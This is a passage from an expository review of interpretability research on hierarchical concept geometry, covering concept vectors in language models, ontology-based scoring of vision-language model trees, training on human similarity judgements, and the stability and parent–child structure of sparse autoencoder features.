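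Gemma's concept vectors came close to this pattern across the WordNet hierarchy. Choe and colleagues also show that cosine similarities between the vectors reflect the distances between the concepts in WordNet.

The LessWrong post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* objects that the same right angles appear "practically everywhere", even where there is no hierarchy. Simple arithmetic with plain averages of the words' vectors is enough to show how this can happen. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives the formula for the actual concept vectors, which also accounts for how the words' vectors vary.

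Take six unrelated words (dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist and diamond) whose vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, as random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly are. Let the parent p be the average of all six, and the child c the average of the first three. Then

$$p \cdot p = 6 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad c \cdot p = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{6},$$

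so (c − p) · p = 0. The right angle appears because the parent's words include the child's, whatever the words mean.

In a reply, Park reports that randomly shuffled unembeddings do produce right angles for this reason. Park therefore describes a stricter test, which splits the data so that the parent's words no longer include the child's. For the six unrelated words, estimating the parent from the last three and the child from the first three gives a cosine of −0.71 instead of 0. If real concepts still give a cosine near 0 after the split, the words' meanings must be contributing to the right angle.

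### An explanation from word co-occurrence

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* traces the pattern to a simple property of text. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other. "Tree", for example, occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". After correcting for how common each word is, the paper finds that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links d between two words:

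$$f(d) = \alpha e^{-\beta d}.$$

This is enough to predict the geometry of word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words found near it. Take four words, bird, fish, flower and tree, and suppose that f is 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for two animals or two plants, and 0.1 for an animal with a plant. The strength of a contrast between words is an eigenvalue of the table of f values. It is 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2 for animals against plants, but only 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for bird against fish. The vectors spread out most along the strongest contrasts, so the broadest split in the taxonomy separates them most, followed by narrower splits. The paper proves that this order holds for any full binary tree in which co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

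The paper tests the theory on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. In both word2vec's vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the main directions matched the predictions much better than they did after the words were shuffled. Vectors calculated from the exponential formula alone, without a language model, also reproduced the near-right angles between parents and children.

The paper estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so about 70% of the words used for a child were also used for its parent. Some of the purely arithmetical effect therefore remains. The paper's control replaces the true parent with a wrong one, which generally removes both the shared words and the relation in meaning, so it can't separate their effects.

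Even if the geometry reflects meaning, it doesn't show that Gemma uses a hierarchy to generate text. A model that has only learned which words occur together would have similar vectors. Both studies also take WordNet's concepts as given and check whether the vectors fit them. This method can confirm that "mammal" lies under "animal", but can't discover a group that WordNet lacks, such as the one CLIP formed from swimming pools and billiard tables.

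### From child to parent in the middle layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked at the layers where the model is still working out its answer. They used five hierarchies, covering places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms, with names of several tokens such as "Babe Ruth". For each level of each hierarchy they estimated a linear map from a child's activations s to its parent's:

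$$R(s) = W s + b.$$

Running the map backwards from the parent "Japan" gives a direction that the activations for Japanese cities should share. To find the parent of a new city, the method picks the candidate whose direction has the largest inner product with the city's activations. Because the directions come from the map, the method also works for parents absent from its training data. For example, the researchers trained it on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested it on places in Asia and Africa.

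They also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. Given "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the activations for "Paris" and added the one for Germany. The edit succeeded if the model then rated Germany as more likely than France. The table gives results for two of the four models, on examples that all four had answered correctly beforehand:

| Hierarchy | Llama 3.1 8B: parent identified | Llama 3.1 8B: edit succeeded | Qwen3 14B: parent identified | Qwen3 14B: edit succeeded |
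|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

The results for organisms show why the second test matters. In Qwen3 14B, the method identified the right parent 80% of the time, but the edits changed the answer only 12% of the time. Someone could therefore recover much of the biological taxonomy from this model and still not know what it relies on to answer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the information it uses to answer may not be linear.

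The mistakes can occur at any level. In Llama, the method correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans but then placed it among the fish. It also placed the Chinese city of Leping correctly in Eastern Asia but wrongly in India, so the levels it recovered contradicted each other.

Maps trained on one hierarchy often identified parents in another, but edits using these maps mostly failed. The information that affects answers seems to occupy a different part of the activation space in each domain. Within a domain, the method worked best when limited to about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions.

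### Scoring image models against three ontologies

Schwalbe and colleagues built trees from 13 vision-language models (nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, and one each of ALIGN and FLAVA) by clustering one vector per class. The class vectors came from training images, from text descriptions, or from the average of the two. Repeating this on four image datasets produced 156 trees.

They scored each tree against three general-purpose ontologies, SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. Large ontologies can contain loops, in which a concept is its own ancestor, so the researchers first deleted links until no loops remained.

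The score checks every link from a parent u to a child v. It first replaces each node with ρ, the most specific ontology concept that covers all the classes below that node. It then counts the links δ on the shortest path down from ρ(u) to ρ(v) in the ontology:

$$S_{\text{edge}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{0.5\,\delta}\right), \qquad S_{\text{onto}} = \text{average of } S_{\text{edge}} \text{ over all links}.$$

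If a link goes from "animal" to "canine" and the ontology goes from animal to mammal to canine, δ is 2 and the score is 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, so skipping one level is not penalized. With δ = 4, the score would be 0.5. If the ontology has no path down, as from "canine" to "equine", the score is 0.

The score is more lenient than it looks. Because ρ(u) covers every class below u, it also covers every class below v. In an ontology where each concept has only one parent, a path from ρ(u) to ρ(v) therefore always exists, and no link can score 0. Suppose "object" is two links above "animal", which is two links above "bird". A tree that groups bird with cat scores 1 on the link to bird. A tree that groups bird with plane has "object" as the parent, so the same link scores 0.5. The mistake lowers the score only by making the path longer, and in an ontology with fewer levels it might not lower the score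 at all. This probably helps explain why the trees for 200 bird species scored 0.97 or more against SUMO and OpenCyc, since a general ontology has few levels between "bird" and a species.

Higher consistency tended to go with lower accuracy and with lower faithfulness, the ratio of accuracy with the tree to accuracy without it. The last column uses an alternative score, which measures how far the name given to each node lies from the ontology concept that covers its classes:

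| Ontology | Accuracy and consistency | Faithfulness and consistency | Accuracy and alternative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | −0.46 | −0.63 | −0.46 |
| OpenCyc | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Yago | −0.30 | −0.61 | +0.39 |

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that telling classes apart consistently trades off against arranging them as people do. All nine correlations are statistically significant, but accuracy accounts for only about 21% of the variation in consistency with SUMO, 9% with Yago and 5% with OpenCyc. The relationship with Yago also reverses under the alternative score.

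### Pictures against text

The trees depended strongly on whether the class vectors came from pictures or text. Pictures gave accuracies about 22 percentage points higher on average, while text gave consistency scores about 0.015 higher. The two kinds of tree also had little in common. The researchers counted the edits needed to turn one into the other, as a share of the edits needed to delete the first and build the second. The average share for each model was between 0.56 and 0.65, compared with about 0.54 for two random trees with 1,000 classes. Training CLIP to match a picture of a cat with the word "cat" evidently doesn't make its image and text halves arrange their classes alike.

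Part of the contrast comes from the different inputs the researchers gave each half. The picture vectors are averages of labelled training photographs, so they are built from examples of what the model has to recognise. The text vectors come from WordNet's synonyms and definitions. A definition usually names a broader category, as in "a feline mammal", so some of the human taxonomy may have entered through the text. The small advantage in consistency is therefore weak evidence that the text encoder itself has learned a more human hierarchy.

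Results for the separate collections also complicate the trade-off:

| Pictures | Source of class vectors | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Consistency with Yago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pictures | 87.9% | 96.9% | 0.708 |
| | Both | 88.6% | 97.7% | 0.709 |
| | Text | 83% | 88.1% | 0.710 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Pictures | 66% | 61.2% | 0.713 |
| | Both | 68% | 66.4% | 0.752 |
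| | Text | 56% | 36.0% | 0.757 |
| Bird species (200 classes) | Pictures | 75.4% | 56.2% | 0.871 |
| | Both | 68.5% | 31.1% | 0.910 |
| | Text | 4.4% | 25% | 0.824 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Pictures | 68.5% | 38.4% | 0.775 |
| | Both | 71.4% | 34.2% | 0.797 |
| | Text | 62.7% | 5.6% | 0.795 |

Adding text to the images raised both accuracy and consistency on three of the four datasets, though the gains on CIFAR-10 were tiny. This suggests that a human-like arrangement doesn't always reduce accuracy.

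### Why large trees are less faithful

Averaged over models and sources of class vectors, faithfulness fell from 94% with 10 classes to 55% with 100 and 26% with 1,000. On ImageNet, the models classified 67.5% of pictures correctly without the tree, but only 18% by following its branches. Even if it looks sensible, a tree this inaccurate is a poor account of how the model classifies pictures.

Larger trees offer more chances to take a wrong turn. The longest path averaged about 6 steps with 10 classes and 51 with 1,000. If each decision were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting every decision right would be 89% over 6 decisions and 36% over 50. On ImageNet, pictures followed the correct path for only 39% of its length on average, although Schwalbe and colleagues had hoped that most wrong turns would come near the end, where they would matter less.

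The method of walking down the tree contributes to the problem because, unlike a neural-backed decision tree, it takes the closest branch at each node and can't recover from a wrong one. Schwalbe and colleagues tried a different remedy, which stops at a parent when none of its children is similar enough to the picture. On the three larger collections, this brought the answer closer to the last correct node in the tree but no closer to the true class in SUMO, so people wouldn't consider the answer any closer.

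### From correlation to trade-off

The negative correlations pool results from very different tasks. CIFAR-10 has easy classes that are far apart in an ontology, such as frog and truck, so accuracy is high and consistency with SUMO is only about 0.8. Trees built from text for the bird species have an accuracy of 4.4% and a consistency of 0.98. Pooling such results produces a negative correlation even if no model has to sacrifice accuracy for consistency. The significance tests also treat the 156 trees as independent, although every model contributed 12 of them.

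The pattern disappears when models are compared by their average results, which removes the differences between collections. Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy and consistency, calculated from the published averages, is about +0.5 for Yago, +0.4 for SUMO and 0 for OpenCyc. With so few models, none of these differs reliably from zero. The most accurate model, the larger version of SigLIP, also has the highest consistency with both Yago and SUMO. Schwalbe and colleagues also compare models this way and observe that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its plausibility.

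Even a clear correlation across models would not establish the cause. SigLIP and the smallest CLIP differ in their training data, training method and architecture, and any of these could affect both accuracy and the arrangement of classes. To learn how agreement with human hierarchies affects accuracy, a designer needs to see what happens when one model's hierarchy changes and the rest stays the same.

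### Changing the tree

Wan and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2020. They trained the same type of network, ResNet18, with a tree built from its own weights and with WordNet's tree:

| Pictures | Network without a tree | Tree from the network's weights | WordNet's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.82% | 94.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 74.08% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 64.23% | 60.26% |

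WordNet's tree did worse each time, by about half a point with 10 classes, 3 points with 100 and 4 points with 200. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because WordNet records similarity in meaning, while a classifier has to work with similarity in appearance.

This is better evidence than the correlations that matching a human hierarchy reduces performance, because the architecture and the pictures stay the same. The reduction is modest, and it applies to classifiers that have to predict by following the tree. The result also provides little evidence about later vision-language models, which learn from captions as well as pictures. The comparison didn't include a random tree, so it doesn't show how much of WordNet's structure helped the network and how much hindered it.

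Schwalbe and colleagues changed the hierarchy of finished models instead. They trained a small two-layer network to move each model's picture vectors so that the distances between classes would match a chosen tree. In one test the target was the valid SUMO tree closest to the model's own. In another, which served as a check on the method, they swapped two randomly chosen classes in the model's tree, such as automobile and frog. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with each picture assigned to the nearest class average:

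| Model | Before | After swapping two classes | After moving towards SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 px) | 96% | 86% | 84% |
| FLAVA | 92% | 79% | 78% |
| SigLIP (224 px) | 93% | 84% | 82% |

Moving a finished model's vectors towards the SUMO tree lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points, and a meaningless swap lowered it by 9 to 14. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from rearranging the vectors in this way, whatever the target. The method covered only 11% to 29% of the distance to the SUMO tree, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate a model would be if it fully agreed with SUMO.

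### Training on human judgements

A larger experiment found that greater agreement with people can improve a model. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared the same image models before and after training on human judgements of similarity rather than on a taxonomy. The judgements came from an existing collection of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, each of whom had picked the odd one out from sets of three pictures.

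A model can take the same test. If S holds the similarities between the vectors of pictures i, j and k, the probability that the model pairs i with j and rejects k is

$$q(i,j) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

Suppose a model gives a lizard and a fern a similarity of 2, the lizard and a dog 1, and the fern and the dog 0. It has a 67% chance of pairing the lizard with the fern and a 24% chance of pairing it with the dog, so it would usually choose the dog as the odd one out, while most people would choose the fern. One of the original models made mistakes of this kind, placing lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

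The human answers cover only 1,854 objects, which is too few for training a large model directly. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore worked in stages:

1. They fitted a linear transformation to one large model, the teacher, so that its choices matched people's, including how unsure people were.
2. They grouped the ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters using the teacher's vectors, and drew 10 million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
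3. The teacher estimated how people would answer each set.
4. They trained other models, the students, to give the same probabilities.

To see which levels of the hierarchy improved, the researchers collected new human answers for three kinds of set: pictures from three very different categories, pictures from a single category, and two pictures of one class with one of another. The original models did worst on the first kind, agreeing with the majority human choice between 36% and 57% of the time. After training, this rose to between 66% and 69%. That is higher than the 62% agreement among the people themselves, which is possible because the majority choice is steadier than any one person's. On sets from a single category, the trained models reached 59% to 63%. The models trained to classify pictures were already good at separating classes, and changed little on the third kind of set.

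The students' vectors also moved in a hierarchical pattern. Pictures from the same basic category moved closest together, those that shared only a broader category moved somewhat closer, and those from different broad categories moved apart. Lizards, for example, ended up near other animals.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested the students on ordinary classification tasks. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. DINOv2, a model trained without labels, became 2.7 times as accurate on pictures of pets. All the models improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. They also improved on four tests called BREEDS, in which the test pictures show different kinds of a category from those in training. For example, a model might learn "dog" from some breeds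 and have to recognise others.

The same models became both more human-like and more accurate on most tests, so agreement with people does not have to lower accuracy. A published taxonomy might not have the same effect, because people judging similarity can consider appearance and context and can express doubt, while an is-a link records none of this. The BREEDS tests also favour human-like groups, because people defined the broad categories the models have to recognise.

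The students may have gained from the teacher as well as from the human answers. The teacher is a large model, and training a weaker model to copy a stronger one often improves it. Comparing each student before and after training can't separate these effects. Training a student to copy the same teacher without the human adjustment would show how much the teacher contributes. Muttenthaler and colleagues did compare the human-aligned model with an unaligned control on people's similarity judgements. Where the two models disagreed, every participant agreed more often with the aligned one, so the human answers account for at least some of the closer agreement with people.

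Full agreement may not be the right goal either. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that people's judgements contain contradictions and may vary between cultures, and that their own models ignore the context in which people compare things. A cook could reasonably group a lobster with a lemon while a zoologist groups it with a beetle, and a single set of similarities can't represent both judgements.

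## Whether there is one stable learned hierarchy to refer to

Two people auditing the same model need a common hierarchy, even though a cook and a zoologist can use different ones. If one auditor reports that the model relies on its "lobster" node and the other can't find it, they can't tell whether they disagree about the model or only about the vocabulary. An auditor checking two years later whether a fault is gone has the same problem. Users of the Gene Ontology can cite a term and a release, but a node in a learned hierarchy is often just a numbered feature in one trained SAE.

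Publishing the SAE lets everyone refer to the same feature by the same number. But each time developers update the model, someone has to train a new SAE. If retraining changes the features even when the model stays the same, an auditor who finds a node missing from the new SAE can't conclude that the model has lost the concept.

### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an SAE's features depend on the random seed, which sets its starting weights. They trained SAEs on the same model's activations in the same order and varied only the seed. Because an SAE's features come in no particular order, they matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors, which determine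 when features fire, and once on the decoder vectors, which the features add to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. This test is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between matched vectors.

Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the shared fraction was 30%. A link in a hierarchy can reappear only if both features it connects reappear. If features reappeared independently of one another, at most about 18% of links (0.42²) could reappear on Pythia. This estimate is rough because common features tend to reappear more often than rare ones.

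Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE, which had a similarity of 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words.

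Paulo and Belrose found that overlap increased with longer training and was higher with an L1 penalty (the λ term) than with a fixed number of active features. They cite earlier work in which small SAEs trained on GPT-2 with an L1 penalty shared over 90% of their features. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, which is a problem for anyone who wants a detailed hierarchy.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained SAE. Stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. An auditor still can't ignore them, because a feature may have little average effect only because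 it fires rarely, and the fault the auditor is looking for may also be rare.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can reflect a stable space. Suppose one SAE learns three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2).$$

Both sets of vectors span the whole space, but no vector in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches. Two auditors using different sets could still agree on the space, but they would have no common names for anything in it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

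### Different dictionary sizes

Even if training always produced the same features, auditors would still have to agree on how many to extract. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there.

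Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of increasing size on GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of these 657 fired on "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller SAE had evidently missed something. The same happened at each step up to 12,288 features.

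Larger SAEs also replace general features with combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of three shapes in three colours. A small SAE with six features can represent each picture with two of them, such as "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine features can give every combination its own feature and use only one per picture, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The larger SAE then has a "blue square" feature but no "blue" feature to put above it in a hierarchy.

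To test whether real features are combinations of this kind, they trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a first one with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each vector. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the vectors, so these breakdowns are incomplete.

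The parts resembled features that smaller SAEs had learned directly, which suggests that SAEs of different sizes describe related material at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is right and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. An auditor's reference to a learned hierarchy therefore has to include the dictionary size, much as a reference to the Gene Ontology has to include the release.

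### A stable core

Some researchers try to make the dictionary more stable. Paulo and Belrose mention work by Marks and colleagues, who trained two SAEs from different seeds and forced their features to align. Fel and colleagues proposed another method, Archetypal SAE, for vision models.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue instead that ordinary SAEs already share a stable core. Their theory assumes that a model builds each text's vector from a fixed list of directions, or atoms:

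$$f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

with only a few of the strengths z above zero for any text. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the vectors exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one text. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold every atom learns the most common ones, provided it uses the right number of active features. Larger SAEs should therefore keep what smaller ones found and add rarer atoms.

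They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in each of the five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal components, an older way of finding directions in data, the share never exceeded 15%.

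The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. A feature for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% in the one with 2,048 features, and 95% in the largest. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest. In the largest SAE on Google's embedding model, they found 114,762 parent–child pairs, including a chain from "food" through "potatoes" to "hash browns".

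These results are the best evidence so far for a lasting set of nodes, but they don't contradict Paulo and Belrose. Under the theory, rare features should vary, and the 4,096-feature SAE's persistent features would make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary. The largest SAEs for the two embedding models shared about 11,000 features, or 8%. Peng and colleagues have yet to test the theory on the internal activations of language models, where the other studies found instability.

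For parents and children, the theory fixes when features fire but not their directions. If a parent p is active whenever its child c is, then for any μ ≥ 0

$$z_p\,p + z_c\,c = (z_p + \mu z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c - \mu p).$$

The right-hand side increases the parent's contribution and changes the child's direction, but the total is the same and both features fire on the same inputs as before. Two SAEs could therefore have features that fire on the same inputs and still fail a test that compares their directions, so an auditor should identify nodes in a hierarchy by when they fire.

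*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to do so. Stecher and colleagues trained separate SAEs at seven points during the training of Pythia-160M and matched features by their firing patterns. They found 51 features that lasted through at least four of the six later points, out of about 2,400 active at the end. These features' firing patterns had largely settled after the first 1% of training, but their directions kept changing. The researchers predict, but haven't tested, that fine-tuning will also change the directions and leave the firing patterns intact, which would help the auditor who returns in two years.

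Some of the lasting features are hard to interpret. Removing the 19 that were hardest to label, many of which respond to broken characters, raised the model's loss about as much as removing all 51. Removing the 32 with clearer labels had no measurable effect. The estimate for the 19 is very uncertain, but it doesn't support the idea that a stable core will consist of familiar concepts.

### Why sparsity works against parents and children

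Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains why strict parent–child pairs are hard to find. He proves that in an optimal solution to the loss with an L1 penalty, no feature fires only while another is active. A "Labrador" feature would fire only while a "dog" feature does, so an optimal solution can't contain both.

As the example of "short" and "starts with S" showed, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Even a small step towards it does so. For a small ε,

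$$z_p\,p + z_c\,c = (z_p - \varepsilon z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c + \varepsilon p).$$

The reconstruction stays the same, but the total strength falls, even after scaling the new child direction back to length 1. This holds unless the features point in exactly the same direction. Repeating the step leads to full absorption, where "dog" no longer fires on labradors.

The step works because "dog" always has some strength to give up. If "labrador" sometimes fired alone, keeping the reconstruction exact would require a negative strength for "dog", which the SAE doesn't allow. Dorrell's condition makes this precise. For a pair of features at angle θ, it requires that

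$$-\cos\theta \in \mathrm{conv}\left\{\frac{z_c - \bar{z}_c}{\bar{z}_c} \;:\; z_p = 0\right\},$$

where z̄_c is the child's average strength, its minimum is 0, and "conv" stands for the range between the lowest and highest values in the set. If "labrador" averages 0.1 and is always 0 when "dog" is off, the only value is (0 − 0.1)/0.1 = −1. Then cos θ must be 1, and the two features are identical. A single input with "labrador" at strength 1 and "dog" off would stretch the range to 9 and allow any angle.

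Dorrell checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 small with web text and found that none of the 14 million pairs among its 3,700 most active features broke the condition. Some pairs did break it when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words, rare in the training text, fired so often on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. Two auditors could therefore draw different links between the features of the same SAE if they ran it on different text.

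Dorrell's theory covers ordinary dictionary learning without the limits that a real encoder adds, and a Matryoshka loss changes the balance. It also differs from Peng and colleagues' theory about very large SAEs. Dorrell shows that, with enough features, it is optimal to give every data point its own, so features can keep splitting. Peng and colleagues expect parent and child features to appear together, because they fix the number of active features at the right value instead of rewarding every reduction in that number. Their prefix experiment supports this, but people training an SAE don't know the right value in advance.

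### Seven requirements and six kinds of SAE

Trained SAEs contain near-misses, such as a parent that is active 95% of the time its child is, and people can still build a hierarchy from those. Grandien and colleagues set out what such a hierarchy should satisfy, with "tennis" and "tennis racket" as their example:

| Requirement | Meaning for "tennis" and its children |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand each feature |
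| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" |
| Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" have something in common |
| Activation implication | When "tennis racket" fires, "tennis" fires too |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, "tennis" is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" fires, one of its children usually does |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" gets stronger as its children do |

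The activation-implication score is the share of the child's inputs on which the parent also fires:

$$s_{ai}(p,c) = P\big(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1\big),$$

where A is 1 if a feature is active and 0 if not. Take six pictures and, for simplicity, one child:

| Picture | Strength of "tennis" | Strength of "tennis racket" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 |
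| 6 | 6 | 0 |

The child, "tennis racket", fires on five pictures and the parent, "tennis", fires on four of those, so the implication score is 0.8. On the fifth picture, the child has completely absorbed the parent. Without that picture the score would be 1, but "tennis" would still get weaker as "tennis racket" got stronger, with a rank correlation of −1. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, and checking only whether features are on or off can't detect it.

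To measure how specific a feature is, they take the average similarity of the pictures that activate it. They tried this on ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, where the child came out as more specific in 94% of links. They then trained six kinds of SAE on the image vectors of CLIP, with three seeds each, and extracted a graph from each as described earlier. These are the averages:

| SAE | Features in the graph | Links | Features below the second level |
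|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 64 active features | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Separate groups with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested numbers of active features | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies have two levels. The exception is a Matryoshka SAE that must rebuild each input from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on. Even in that SAE, specificity clearly increases only between the top two levels. About 1,700 of its features overlap heavily with a sibling, mostly at the lower levels, so the extra levels may consist partly of near-duplicates.

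The ordinary SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, but its parents and children rarely fired together, and their strengths were inconsistent. Matryoshka training improved this. Bussmann and colleagues' version, which uses nested dictionaries, mostly learned abstract features, and its children were hardly more specific than its parents. Every kind of SAE that produced a graph had many groups in which the parent weakened as its children strengthened. The main patterns were similar on DINOv2 and on the image side of Gemma 4, which suggests that they come from SAE training rather than from one model.

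The hierarchical SAE has its parent-child links built in, so it scored well on whether parents and children fire together, but its levels meant little. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to rooms, and the pictures that most activated one of them had nothing obvious in common. Muchane and colleagues found sensible children for features such as marriage, though they worked with text and about 16,000 parents instead of 361. The failure may therefore depend on the setting, but it shows that building in the links doesn't ensure a meaningful hierarchy.

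Other examples from Grandien and colleagues are readable but odd. A "birds" feature has children for chickens and for angels, probably because angels have wings and feathers. Roosters, hens and eggs sit below chickens. Like the "pool" feature, this reveals something about CLIP that a zoologist's taxonomy would hide. A less useful parent feature responds mainly to birds in flight against open sky and has children for the moon, plants and birds. The automatic naming method labelled it "asheville", after the city.

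The sizes of these graphs barely changed between seeds. The ordinary SAE's graph, for example, varied by about 42 features around its average of 2,120. Grandien and colleagues take this as a sign that training doesn't affect the learned structure much, but equal counts are weaker evidence than matching features. Two graphs could each have 2,120 features and 3,011 links without sharing any features. The graphs also depend on the rule for drawing links. When they compared activation strengths with a form of cosine similarity instead of counting joint activations, the matching-pursuit graph went from empty to about 500 features, though its child features were usually no more specific than their parents.

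### Whether a tree is the right shape

In the ordinary SAE's graph, about 1,960 features have at least one parent, with 3,011 parent links in total, or about 1.5 parents each. In the deepest graph the average is 2.1. The Einstein feature, which has scientific, German and famous parts, also has no obvious single parent. A tree allows only one parent per feature, so it would have to drop many of these links. Some of them may be spurious, though, since a child can fire together with features that have little to do with it.

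Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, try to separate necessary parents from spurious ones with a method called AG-SAE. It judges a child's parents as a complete set P, which can be empty. All the parents in the set must be active on most of the child's inputs, and together they must resemble what the child contributes:

$$S_{\text{rep}}(c,P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p\big\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z_c d_c\|^2},$$

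averaged over inputs where the child fires. Here z is a feature's strength and d is its direction. Suppose that on one input the child contributes (3, 3), feature A contributes (3, 0) and feature B contributes (0, 2). A alone scores 1 − 9/18 = 0.5 and B alone scores 0.44, but the two together score 0.94. AG-SAE keeps a set only if it beats its own subsets and other rivals by a margin. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, which rules out copies.

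AG-SAE then uses the links in training. Where a child has absorbed part of a parent, it returns that part to the parent, using the rearrangement Peng and colleagues describe. It adds features where the reconstruction keeps failing, chooses every parent set again, and repeats the cycle until the graph stabilizes.

In a test on artificial data with 24 features, eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE found the correct set of parents for all 24 features, Luo and colleagues' method for 10, and Tree SAE for 8. The test favours AG-SAE, because in these data a child can fire only when all its parents do, and the other two methods can't give a child two parents.

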